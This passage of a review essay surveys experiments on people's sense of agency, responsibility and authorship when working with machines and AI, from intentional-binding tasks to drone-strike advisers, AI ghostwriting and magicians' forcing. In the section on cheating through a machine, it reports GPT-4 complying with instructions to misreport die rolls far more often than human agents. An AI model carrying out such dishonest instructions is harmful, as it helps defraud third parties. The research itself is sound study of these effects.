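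The published averages, −42 and +31 ms, are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. They don't cancel exactly, possibly because the researchers removed the 1.6% of trials with the most extreme residuals after fitting the regression. Didion and colleagues report that the raw errors in the first experiment followed a similar pattern, but that could still be true if people underestimated every interval. Pfister's team also used residuals but avoided this problem by comparing leaders with followers.

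The tests against zero mainly show that people shortened the interval after their own key press more than the interval between two events on the computer. Kong and colleagues found the same difference with no instructions involved. Testing whether instructing the computer creates any feeling of agency over the movement would require trials in which the voice spoke and the ghost moved without an instruction. If people estimated the interval between the voice and the movement the same way with and without an instruction, the conclusion would stand.

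The ratings from the second experiment are easier to interpret. Participants rated how far they felt they had caused the ghost to move, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement"). Ratings were mostly high when participants had chosen the direction and mostly low when the computer had. Success doesn't explain the difference, since ratings in the general condition were low whether the ghost won or lost points. The ghost needed a key press to move in both conditions, so participants apparently took "caused" to mean deciding where it went. By that standard, a traveller who tells an assistant to book the 9:40 train should feel more strongly that they caused the booking than one who says only "get me there by noon", although both requests led to a booking.

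Didion and colleagues recommend that designers add friction, such as a pause that makes people consider their responsibility before they give an instruction, but their experiments didn't test this. Having a choice to make raised the ratings, so an assistant that returned some choices to its user might raise the judgement of agency more than one that asked the user to reflect.

### A partner that can step in

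People also share tasks with machines without giving them orders, when either could act. Among people, this can produce *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less responsible because somebody else might act. Bystanders in an emergency are the standard example. Beyer and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by having participants stop a ball rolling down a slope before it fell off the end. Participants reported less control over the result when another person could also stop it.

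In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), people tapped a cube to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They felt less control when a robot could stop it too. A mechanical pump did not have this effect, so the researchers attribute the reduced feeling of control to people's belief that the robot acts intentionally.

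Le and colleagues moved the task online and measured binding as well as ratings. A circle grew on the screen, and participants lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the maximum if it turned red. They worked alone in some blocks and in others with a virtual partner called Bobby, a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle. According to *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers presented Bobby as clearly artificial but said that it would feel "sad" if nobody stopped the circle. Bobby was a program that acted in 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

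A tone sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle changed colour about a second later. Participants reproduced this delay by holding down the space bar, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The timing score, calculated only for trials in which the participant had acted, is the reproduced delay divided by the real one, so a lower score means more binding.

| Condition | Timing score, first experiment (123 people) | Control rating, first experiment | Timing score, second experiment (102 people) | Control rating, second experiment |
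|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.98 | 69 | 0.89 | 72 |
| Bobby watches but cannot act | – | – | 0.87 | 70 |
| Bobby can act | 0.91 | 63 | 0.84 | 62 |

When Bobby could act, people felt less in control but showed more binding. Like Beyer's team, Le and colleagues explain the lower ratings by suggesting that thinking about what the partner might do complicates the decision to act. They suggest two reasons for the increase in binding. One is that participants had an extra option, leaving the job to Bobby, and having more options has increased binding in other studies. The other is that the brain may mark its own actions more strongly when it has to tell them apart from somebody else's.

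The condition in which Bobby only watched tested whether its mere presence caused these effects. Presence clearly did not explain the ratings, since people felt as much control with Bobby watching as they did alone, and less when it could act. The result for binding is ambiguous, because the score with Bobby watching fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either. Le and colleagues suggest that binding rises only when the partner can act, but binding did not differ significantly between Bobby watching and Bobby acting (p = 0.20).

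*The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* (Burke, 2024), the doctoral thesis that first reported these two experiments, describes another that made the same comparison with 132 people. The timing scores were 0.81 and 0.80, a negligible difference, while the control ratings again fell when Bobby could act, from 68 to 63. Burke points out that Bobby's face stayed on the screen only when it was watching, which might have increased binding in that condition. Still, neither experiment shows that a partner's ability to act increases binding by more than its presence does. Even the evidence for a difference between working alone and working with Bobby is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.3 in the first experiment and 3 for both together.

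The fall in ratings is much better established, and it doesn't seem to depend on what people think the partner is. Burke told some participants that their partner was Bobby and others that it was a pre-programmed computer, and found no difference on either measure. In three other experiments in the thesis, ratings fell whether the supposed partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a computer. This conflicts with the role that Ciardo's team gives to intentions. But one laboratory used a physical robot and the other used icons on a screen, so the conflict may be less direct than it looks.

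Le and colleagues treat control as constant across the conditions because participants could always press the key, but pressing it made less difference when Bobby was there as a backup. Someone working alone who failed to press lost the maximum number of points every time. With Bobby, they would have lost the maximum in only about 70% of trials. Participants' ratings were 5 to 10 points out of 100 lower with Bobby, and this drop may reflect a real, if modest, loss of control rather than a social bias.

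In the joystick experiments, by contrast, a computer could take over most of the control before ratings fell. This is most likely because the joystick software hid its corrections, whereas in the circle task a message after every trial told participants who had stopped the circle.

### Computer partners compared with human ones

In a 2011 experiment, Obhi and Hall found binding in both members of a pair who pressed a space bar together. They proposed that two people acting together form a shared "we" that feels agency as a unit. They also ran a companion experiment with a computer as the partner. According to Didion and colleagues, binding in that experiment did not follow the pattern seen in human pairs, although participants still judged that they had caused the outcome when the experimenters told them so. The binding result suggested that people don't form a shared "we" with a machine.

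*Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions* compared a human partner, a humanoid robot and a bare servomotor in a joint task with 28 people. Participants' time estimates indicated a sharp loss of agency with the servomotor, over both its actions and their own. In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues report that watching a toy robot act can give people some sense of agency over its actions, but only if they see it as a social actor rather than an object.

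*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared the partners under more closely matched conditions. Each of 46 students held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Pressing a button produced a tone 300, 500 or 700 ms later, and the student estimated the delay. In some blocks the student controlled the cursor alone. In others the cursor's position was the average of the student's position and that of another student or a computer, and the arm pulled the student's hand towards the cursor. The computer chose a button at random and never switched, so it practically dragged the student through the press.

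At the end, the students rated how much they had felt that they were intentionally pressing the button, from −3 to +3. The average rating was 2.6 alone, 0.2 with another student and −2.2 with the computer. Their time estimates, however, did not differ significantly. Averaged over the three delays for the 41 students in the analysis, the estimates were 495 ms alone, 518 ms with another student and 488 ms with the computer. So the students showed about as much binding when a machine moved their hand as when they moved it themselves.

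Binding did relate to agency within the human pairs. Students who reported more agency gave shorter estimates, relative to their own estimates when alone, than students who reported less. Their hands also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effect, whether or not the partner has intentions. The blocks always came in the same order, and students rated each condition only once, at the end, which weakens the comparison. But binding seems to have reflected subtle leadership between two people and missed a computer's near-total control, so it is a poor way to detect machines taking over.

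These results are hard to combine with Le's, partly because the tasks differ. Participants in Obhi and Hall's and Woolford and Suzuki's studies shared a single movement with their partner. Le's participants acted by themselves in every trial that counted towards the timing score, although Bobby might have acted. Both situations count as "working with a machine", but there is no reason to expect them to affect binding in the same way.

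### From key presses to AI agents

Today's AI agents can work for hours on one instruction. As in the laboratory tasks, a person starts a process and something else carries it out. The person may or may not have specified what they wanted, and may know that the machine could act without them.

The most obvious difference is the delay between action and outcome. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues put the longest delay at which binding can reveal changes in the sense of agency at about four seconds. When someone asks an AI agent to prepare a market report, only the agent's first reply ("I'll start by looking at...") falls within that limit, since the report itself doesn't arrive until the afternoon.

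Ratings have no such limit, but "specific" means something different for an agent. Didion's computer had one choice to make, left or right, and the participant either made it or didn't. A person who commissions a market report might specify the industry, length and deadline, and leave the agent to decide which companies to include, which figures to trust and what to recommend. The ghost game doesn't show whether such a person will judge their agency by the three things they specified or by the hundreds of decisions they left to the agent. Researchers could find out by asking about particular decisions in the report.

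The laboratory computers also followed every instruction exactly, whereas an AI agent may misread one, ask a question, or do more than the user wanted. Didion and colleagues say that their results may not apply to personal agents or to tasks with serious consequences.

The circle game also differs from using an AI agent in who acts by default. In the game, the participant did most of the work and Bobby was the backup, whereas an AI agent usually does the work and the person can interrupt. Burke found no relation between how often Bobby acted and how much control people felt, but Bobby never acted in more than a minority of trials. If Bobby stopped the circle 95% of the time, the game would be much closer to supervising an agent. People's ratings of control might then fall a long way, or hardly at all if Bobby served their goal well enough.

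Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that people and AI systems should be studied as partners in joint action, and that a system could restore its operator's sense of agency by explaining its intentions, meaning both its overall goal and its next steps. An agent that works for hours has many chances to do this. However, an explanation that comes with the finished report may make users feel more agency without giving them more control over the work. To give them more control, the agent has to explain its plan while they can still change it.

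## Responsibility and authorship when AI advises, decides or writes

Players in the circle game could lose only points. AI systems also advise on loans, prison sentences and military strikes, where a bad decision harms somebody else, and people then care about responsibility as well as control. In the experiment with electric shocks, subordinates who obeyed an order felt less than half as responsible as those who chose for themselves. An AI adviser gives no orders and a person can ignore it, so it may not have a similar effect.

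### Cadets with an AI adviser

Military cadets felt less responsible when they had an AI adviser in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). They played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They completed one block of trials without AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. Some trials were morally difficult, while two other kinds posed no moral conflict.

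The AI's input influenced what the cadets decided in the difficult trials. They reported less responsibility in blocks with either AI than in blocks without one, so the drop doesn't seem to depend on which way the AI leaned. Their implicit agency was higher in difficult trials than in easy ones, but this is a comparison between levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show that the AI raised implicit agency.

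An earlier pilot by the same team shows in more detail how such a task works. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium. A radar display showed a hundred groups of ten allies and, in two thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy killed five allies. An attack killed the enemy, but in the difficult trials it could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10% and 50% that depended on their distance. A cadet who wanted to lose as few allies as possible had to compare those five deaths with

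expected deaths from attacking = allies nearby × probability of hitting them

If 20 allies face a 20% risk of death from an attack, four deaths are expected and attacking is the better choice. At a 30% risk, six deaths are expected and holding fire is better.

Every cadet worked with three kinds of support. A basic display marked the area around the enemy, a gauge also showed the overall risk to allies, and a "yes" or "no" recommendation on attacking indicated the choice with fewer expected deaths. At the end of each block, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

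| Support | Felt responsibility | Choices with the fewest expected deaths, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 84 | 94.1% |
| Display and risk gauge | 72 | 92.6% |
| Display and recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

The cadets felt 12 points less responsible with the gauge, even though it recommended nothing and their choices did not reliably change. Perhaps working out the risk helps make a decision feel like one's own, as choosing a heading seemed to in the autopilot experiment. However, each cadet rated all three kinds of support and could have guessed what the researchers expected. The cadets also still felt largely responsible, since even 59 is well above the middle of the scale.

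Support had no reliable effect on how often the cadets attacked, but the pilot was a weak test of this. Someone who always minimised expected deaths would attack in seven or eight of the 15 difficult trials in a block, and the cadets attacked in 54% of them, so advice that was right on average could not have changed the total much. An AI biased towards attacking or holding fire, as in the 2025 experiment, makes its influence on people easier to detect.

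In the pilot, binding did not change with the level of support, and it was weaker in the difficult trials (119 ms) than in the easy ones (about 146 ms). This contradicts the later finding that implicit agency rises when the choice is morally difficult. Cadets in the pilot thought for 4.6 seconds in difficult trials and less than 3 seconds in easy ones, and the delay they estimated began only when they pressed the key a second time to confirm. By then they could easily have been thinking about different things. Because the two results conflict, I would not base any conclusions on either.

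The fall in felt responsibility is better supported, because a third experiment also found it. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, with or without an AI whose suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. The AI made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, and time pressure did not strengthen this effect. They felt less responsible when working with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when it made a mistake. This suggests that felt responsibility depends on what the AI does as well as on whether it is present.

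*Robots in the moral loop* points out that most research on machines and moral choices uses short encounters and dilemmas with only two options. The drone tasks also offered only two options. A real officer could ask for another look at the target or wait for the allies to move, and someone with more ways to exercise responsibility might also feel more of it.

### Cheating through a machine

Feeling responsible presumably restrains people, so it matters how they behave when they can lie through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-roll task. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

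Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways:

- *Rules.* For each possible roll, they told the machine which number to report.
- *Training data.* They chose one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated, or always six.
- *A goal.* They set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

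In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 597 people to these conditions. In the second, with 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it, and about half did. Apart from the first row, the table covers only the people who used the machine.

| Who reported, and how | Honest participants | 95% interval, machine assigned | 95% interval, machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
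| Machine, given rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Machine, given training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Machine, given a goal | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's discomfort at seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest when they cheat. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie ("if I roll a 2, report a 6"), while someone turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

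Careless answers may have inflated the dial's effect, but they can't account for all of it. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so if everybody had set it at random, 14% would have come out as honest, almost exactly the observed share. But random settings would also have put only 14% at the extreme of pure profit. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could, which is at least twice as many. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the dial.

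The second experiment also provides evidence on motives. The researchers had predicted that more people would use the machine when its interface made cheating easier to excuse, but about half used it with every interface. People who chose the machine were also about as honest as people who had to use it. They should have been less honest if cheats had chosen it for the excuse. Having the excuse seems to have changed how people behaved, but few people seem to have chosen the machine to get it.

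It is unknown whether they felt less responsible. The researchers asked about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The moral-cost explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from what people did, and someone could delegate a lie to a machine and still report feeling fully responsible.

The vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a chatbot, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no reliable difference between the two. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, people intended the chatbot to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than the human agent (85.0%). Ordinary language can still be as vague as a dial setting, as in "Get me the biggest refund you can," which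 names a goal but leaves the method open.

When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. When an agent refuses, the person who gave the instruction has to either drop the request or do the cheating themselves.

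### Handing over a moral choice

The drone experiments assigned an AI to the cadets, so the lower ratings show that people can feel less responsible without trying to. Whether people bring in an AI in order to feel less responsible is a separate question. Earlier research established this motive for delegating to other people. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found that delegating an unfair decision shifts responsibility and reduces punishment by others.

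Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, looked for the same motive with ChatGPT. Participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. This made the experiment take much longer, but about 35% chose it anyway. Those who used ChatGPT gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. Participants with more concern for others were more likely to use it, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt bad about keeping the money. The lower giving therefore probably wasn't just a result of selfish people preferring the AI. People who saw the AI as more responsible were also more likely to use it.

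The most detailed evidence comes from *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), an experiment in which 5,639 people could choose between two charities or delegate the choice. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation would buy vitamin A supplements for seven children. The net was the default. Participants gained nothing either way, and those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Half could delegate to an AI and half to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both.

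The first study had 800 participants, mostly students, and the donation was real for one in ten of them. The second study used broader samples from Germany and the United States, and for some participants the whole choice was hypothetical.

| Participants and stakes | Delegated when offered an AI | Delegated when offered another person |
|---|---|---|
| Students, real donation | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| General public, real donation | 29.7% | 15.9% |
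| General public, hypothetical donation | 25.9% | 20.7% |

Most people kept the decision, but in every row people delegated to the AI more often than to a person. Surveys usually find that people dislike the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech suggest that this dislike weakens when people have to make the decision themselves.

Hüholt and Szech also argue that people used the AI to shed responsibility, because more of them delegated to it when the donation was real. The rise was only four percentage points (p = 0.036), and delegation to a person fell by about five, which Hüholt and Szech had not expected. If people delegate to escape the burden of a real decision, they should also delegate to a person more often when the donation is real. They may have felt uneasy about leaving a real child's fate to a stranger, but this is a guess.

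The students' explanations point to a different motive. Among those who delegated to a person, 44% (about 12 of 27) said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% (about 13 of 68) of those who delegated to the AI, so the number who gave this reason was nearly the same in both groups. More students delegated to the AI than to a person mostly because about 30 of them thought the AI would decide better. Only one person said this of a human delegate.

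Hüholt and Szech suspect that this confidence was partly an excuse. In the second study, people who could delegate to the AI rated its ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could only delegate to a person rated the AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants had no obvious reason to think the AI was better when the money was real, so the higher rating looks like a belief they adopted because it made delegating easier to justify. But they might also have assumed that researchers would let only a competent AI handle real donations. The difference is also small. The confidence was misplaced, since the AI was a neural network trained to reproduce the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.

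Participants who delegated felt about 0.8 points less responsible on a five-point scale than those who decided themselves, and a further 0.2 points less if the delegate was an AI. But participants chose whether to delegate, so those who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. A cleaner test would assign some people to delegate and others to decide, and would tell everyone that the AI only copies other people's choices. If participants still preferred the AI to a human delegate, confidence in its judgement could not be the reason.

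### How observers assign the blame

All of these studies concern people's view of their own responsibility. Observers judging someone else's case have no feeling of agency to report, and work from a description of what happened. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, asked 300 adults to judge one. Each person read about a fictional legal decision that had gone wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. There were three versions:

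- *Low involvement.* The AI found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation.
- *Moderate involvement.* The AI wrote a recommendation with reasons, which the reviewer could check, revise or reject.
- *High involvement.* The AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming.

Readers then rated the reviewer and the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

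| AI involvement | Reviewer's control | Reviewer's ownership of the decision | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.07 | 5.66 | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Moderate | 3.94 | 4.70 | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| High | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The fall in control from 5.07 to 3.32 reflects how readers rated a character. Nobody in the study had or lost control themselves, so the fall is not direct evidence that AI erodes the sense of control. The vignettes also supplied much of the answer. Readers learned that the reviewer only checked for procedural errors, and were then asked whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work. A low rating may show little more than that the reader was paying attention. The ownership questions have the same problem, because they ask whether the decision reflected the reviewer's own judgement. Liu and Li acknowledge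 this, and warn against concluding that loss of control or ownership caused readers to assign less responsibility.

Rated control fell by 1.13 points between low and moderate AI involvement but by only 0.62 between moderate and high, a pattern less obviously built into the design. The larger drop came even though the reviewer in the moderate version could still reject anything the AI wrote. Readers seem to have thought that a person who can veto a recommendation has much less control than a person who writes it. The three versions differ in several ways, so confirming this would require a new experiment that changes only the power to veto.

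Other observers have shifted responsibility towards the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people, who read about a human handling bank loans in a two-member team with either an AI or another human. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story left unclear who was at fault. Some participants imagined being the human member and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100, while others rated somebody else's.

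| Study | Whose responsibility | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person's | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 3 | Own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4 | Own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| 4 | Another person's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically explained the difference. Their views about whether an AI has a mind did not explain it.

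The two sets of results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Liu and Li varied how much of the work the AI did, and the responsibility people assigned shifted with the share of work. Nyilasy and colleagues kept the work the same and replaced a human colleague with an AI, which left only one person in the team to hold responsible. The ambiguity of their stories probably matters too. When readers can't tell who made the mistake, they may blame the human by default, but when they learn that the AI did most of the analysis, they blame the AI more.

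The drone experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison. Cadets felt less responsible with an AI than alone, but any adviser might have lowered their ratings, and a human one might have lowered them more. An older experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), which Hüholt and Szech cite, found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine.

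People are more lenient towards themselves than towards others, whether their teammate is a human or an AI. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants gave themselves about ten points less responsibility than they gave another person when the teammate was human, and about eight points less when it was an AI. But they were only imagining themselves in a story, and faced no consequences for accepting blame. A loan officer facing dismissal might be much less willing to accept it.

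### Work that doesn't feel like one's own

When AI writes a text or composes a tune, the question is usually whether the person feels that the result is theirs, not who is to blame for a mistake. Researchers call the feeling that something is yours *psychological ownership*. It is separate from legal ownership, so an employee can feel that a report is theirs although the company owns it.

*Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (He, 2026) measured ownership and felt agency in 162 students who each had 20 minutes to create 30 seconds of "cyberpunk" music. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had two years or less. With low automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the student developed the melody and structure. With medium automation, it produced phrases and rhythms for the student to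 rework and combine. With high automation, it produced the complete piece from a prompt, and the student could make one small edit. Students rated their ownership and agency on seven-point scales after listening to the result.

| Automation | Ownership, novices | Ownership, trained musicians | Felt agency, novices | Felt agency, trained musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 5.23 | 4.96 | 5.18 |
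| Medium | 4.57 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.63 |
| High | 4.03 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.45 |

Unlike the readers of the legal vignettes, these students actually lost control as the AI took over, and their ratings followed that loss. Trained musicians lost more felt agency than novices did (1.73 points against 1.04), and nearly all of the extra loss came between medium and high automation. He attributes this to a threat to their professional skills. A simpler possibility is that trained musicians lose choices they would have known how to make, while someone who can't write a bass line loses little when an AI writes it. In the steering game, the computer ignored only mistaken commands, and players did not mind.

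He also proposes that automation reduces effort, less effort weakens ownership, and weaker ownership reduces felt agency. This draws on the *IKEA effect*, the tendency to value things more after putting work into making them. The data fit this chain, but the students answered all the questions in one sitting, so its order is an assumption. Felt agency could equally affect ownership. Effort and control also changed together in this task. To separate them, an experimenter could give some students a tedious job that has no influence on the music, such as tagging sound files before the AI composes. If effort alone creates ownership, those students should feel more ownership of the piece than students who didn't do the job.

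### Disowning a text and signing it

How people feel about a piece of work need not match what they tell others about it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a July 2022 study that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Thirty people each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. They wrote one themselves, made another from an AI draft in which they could change up to 30 words, chose a third from three AI drafts, and took the only AI draft on offer for the fourth. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-like website, where a form asked for a title, date and author. The author field was blank, so they could name themselves, the AI, both or anybody else.

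Participants also marked a line from "me" to "AI" to show who should own the text, who controlled its content and who took the lead in writing. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt it was theirs. They did not consider themselves the owners of AI-generated text, yet they often published it without naming the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues named this effect after ghostwriters, whose work is published under other people's names.

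Half the participants got drafts from a model trained on their own writing, and these drafts resembled their style more closely. The others got standard drafts but believed that the AI had learned their style. Actually training the model on participants' writing made no difference to the ghostwriter effect. A text can apparently sound like someone without feeling to them like their own work, so taking part in the writing seems to matter more for a sense of authorship than recognising one's style in the result.

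The ownership question is a slightly odd measure of a feeling, because it asks who *should* own the text. A participant might answer "AI" out of fairness, or because of a view about copyright. Postcards are also a special case because the sender signs them, so some participants may have taken the author field to mean the sender. The study also predates the policies on crediting AI that journals such as *Nature* adopted. People who publish AI text at work today may feel more pressure to disclose it, or more temptation to hide it.

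People also leave human ghostwriters uncredited. In a second study with 96 people, those who believed a human ghostwriter had helped them were *more* willing to say that the text belonged to the ghostwriter than those helped by an AI were to say it belonged to the AI. The gap between whose text they thought it was and whose name they gave was also larger. Both groups offered similar justifications. The name on a document is therefore a poor guide to whether that person feels like its author. If an office switched from writing its letters to approving them, the signatures could all stay the same, and we would have to ask the people who sign the letters whether they still feel like their own.

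## When people feel in control of choices that others have shaped

The signers might sincerely answer that the letters feel like their own, even if an assistant had steered every letter towards the same conclusion. Such influence leaves the usual sources of felt agency in place. When an adviser nudges a person towards an option, the person still weighs it against others, chooses it, acts and gets the expected result. Their movements match the brain's predictions and the result matches their goal, so neither comparison in the modified comparator model detects an error. In the joystick experiments, people could feel in control of a cursor while a computer supplied nine tenths of its position. Influence on a choice occurs even earlier, before there is a movement to compare with a prediction.

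### A card that seems freely chosen

Magicians have long practised this kind of influence, which they call *forcing*. In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, Pailhès and Kuhn tested a force devised by the illusionist Derren Brown that aims to make a spectator think of the three of diamonds. The performer asks the spectator to think of a playing card, which the performer will supposedly "transmit". The performer sketches a diamond shape with their hands while telling the spectator to imagine a screen, and makes pointing gestures that suggest the number three while mentioning the symbols in the middle of the card.

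Ninety people saw the performance, live or on video. They wrote down their card and rated from 0 to 100 how free and how in control they had felt. Sixteen of them (17.8%) named the three of diamonds, compared with fewer than two expected if every card were equally likely. None of the 23 people who watched a version without the gestures named it.

| | Named the three of diamonds | Named another card |
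|---|---|---|
| People | 16 | 74 |
| Felt freedom | 83.5 | 80 |
| Felt control | 77.1 | 73.9 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Most people (72%) noticed at least some of the gestures, but noticing them was unrelated to which card they named. Of the 35 people who named a three of any suit, seven said they knew why, and only three of those mentioned the gestures. One attributed the choice to a habit of counting in threes and a dislike of jewellery.

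The force failed with four people in five, and Pailhès and Kuhn note that magicians rarely use it. But an unlikely target is useful for studying felt freedom, because few people name it by chance. Chance accounts for about two of the 16 people who did, so the other 14 ratings probably come from people the gestures steered. The gestures had probably influenced many people in the comparison group too, since 19 of them named a different three and only about five would have done so by chance. Ratings from people who saw the version without gestures would have made a better comparison. With only 16 people in one group, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop in felt freedom.

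A stronger way to steer a choice is to make one option easier to reach. In *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) laid four cards face down in a row and asked 200 people to push one forward. About 52% pushed the third card from their left, which is easy to reach with the right hand, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Those who pushed it felt as free as everyone else. This is weaker evidence that people feel free when steered than it seems, because roughly half of them would have pushed that card anyway.

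In the second of the two experiments, which had 100 participants, the wording of the request affected how often people took the target card. When the experimenter asked people to "push a card", 60% pushed the target. When she asked them to "choose a card" and then push it, 36% pushed the target, and they also felt freer than the people asked only to push. People who rated their decision as more deliberate were less likely to have taken the target (p = 0.045), but ratings of freedom, control and restriction did not predict which card people took.

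People may have some insight into how they chose if asked the right question. Ratings of deliberation barely correlated with ratings of control (0.07) or freedom (0.14), so averaging them all into a single agency score would hide the one rating that was related to the steering. The link between deliberation and steering is marginal and needs to be replicated, but asking people "How carefully did you consider this?" about an AI's recommendation may be more useful than asking "How much control did you have?"

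### Choices that make no difference

Other forces don't influence the choice but control its outcome. In the Criss-Cross force, the spectator cuts the deck wherever they like. The magician lays the bottom half across the top half, chats briefly, then lifts the upper packet and invites the spectator to take the card they "cut to". That card was on top of the deck from the start, and the spectator would have got it wherever they had cut.

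Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, gave 30 people a card chosen in advance and another 30 the card they had really cut to. Only two people in the forced group realised that their cut hadn't determined the card. The two groups gave similar ratings of control over the card, averaging 47 out of 100 overall, and the Bayes factor favoured "no difference" by 3.8 to 1. However, nobody in either group could see the cards while cutting, so even people who made a real cut couldn't aim for a particular card, and a middling rating was a sensible answer for both groups. The forced group's mistake was believing that their cut had affected which card they got.

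People can also fail to notice when they are given something they didn't choose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person judged, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

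Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when those they mentioned afterwards are included. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike, though more time to decide helped somewhat. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*. The reasons people gave for a choice they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others described the face they had originally picked, so they had kept some trace of the real choice.

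The choices between photographs had low stakes, and someone who ended up with the wrong house would notice. But many decisions that people make with software are more like choosing a photograph than choosing a house, such as which of two similar hotels to book or which of two phrasings to send. A person's fluent explanation of such a choice is poor evidence that they made it.

### Two links, and a measure for only one of them

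Toida uses forcing to separate two links that normally occur together. One is between an action and its outcome ("Did my action produce this?"), and the other is between a person and a choice ("Did this choice come from me?"). Toida calls the second link *authorship binding*. The name is slightly confusing because authorship binding involves no shift in perceived time and has no established test.

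Intentional binding concerns only the link between action and outcome. Suppose spectators in the three of diamonds experiment confirmed their card by pressing a key, and a tone followed 250 ms later. The key, the tone, the delay and the belief that the key press causes the tone would be the same whether the gestures had suggested the card or the spectator had thought of it unaided. The press would be voluntary in both cases, and the number of options, which can affect binding, would also be the same. So whichever theory of binding is right, it gives no reason to expect the steered spectators to show less of it.

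Two simple quantities help to keep the links apart:

- influence on the choice = share of people who pick an option with the influence − share who pick it without
- control over the outcome = chance of the outcome if the person picks that option − chance of it if they pick another

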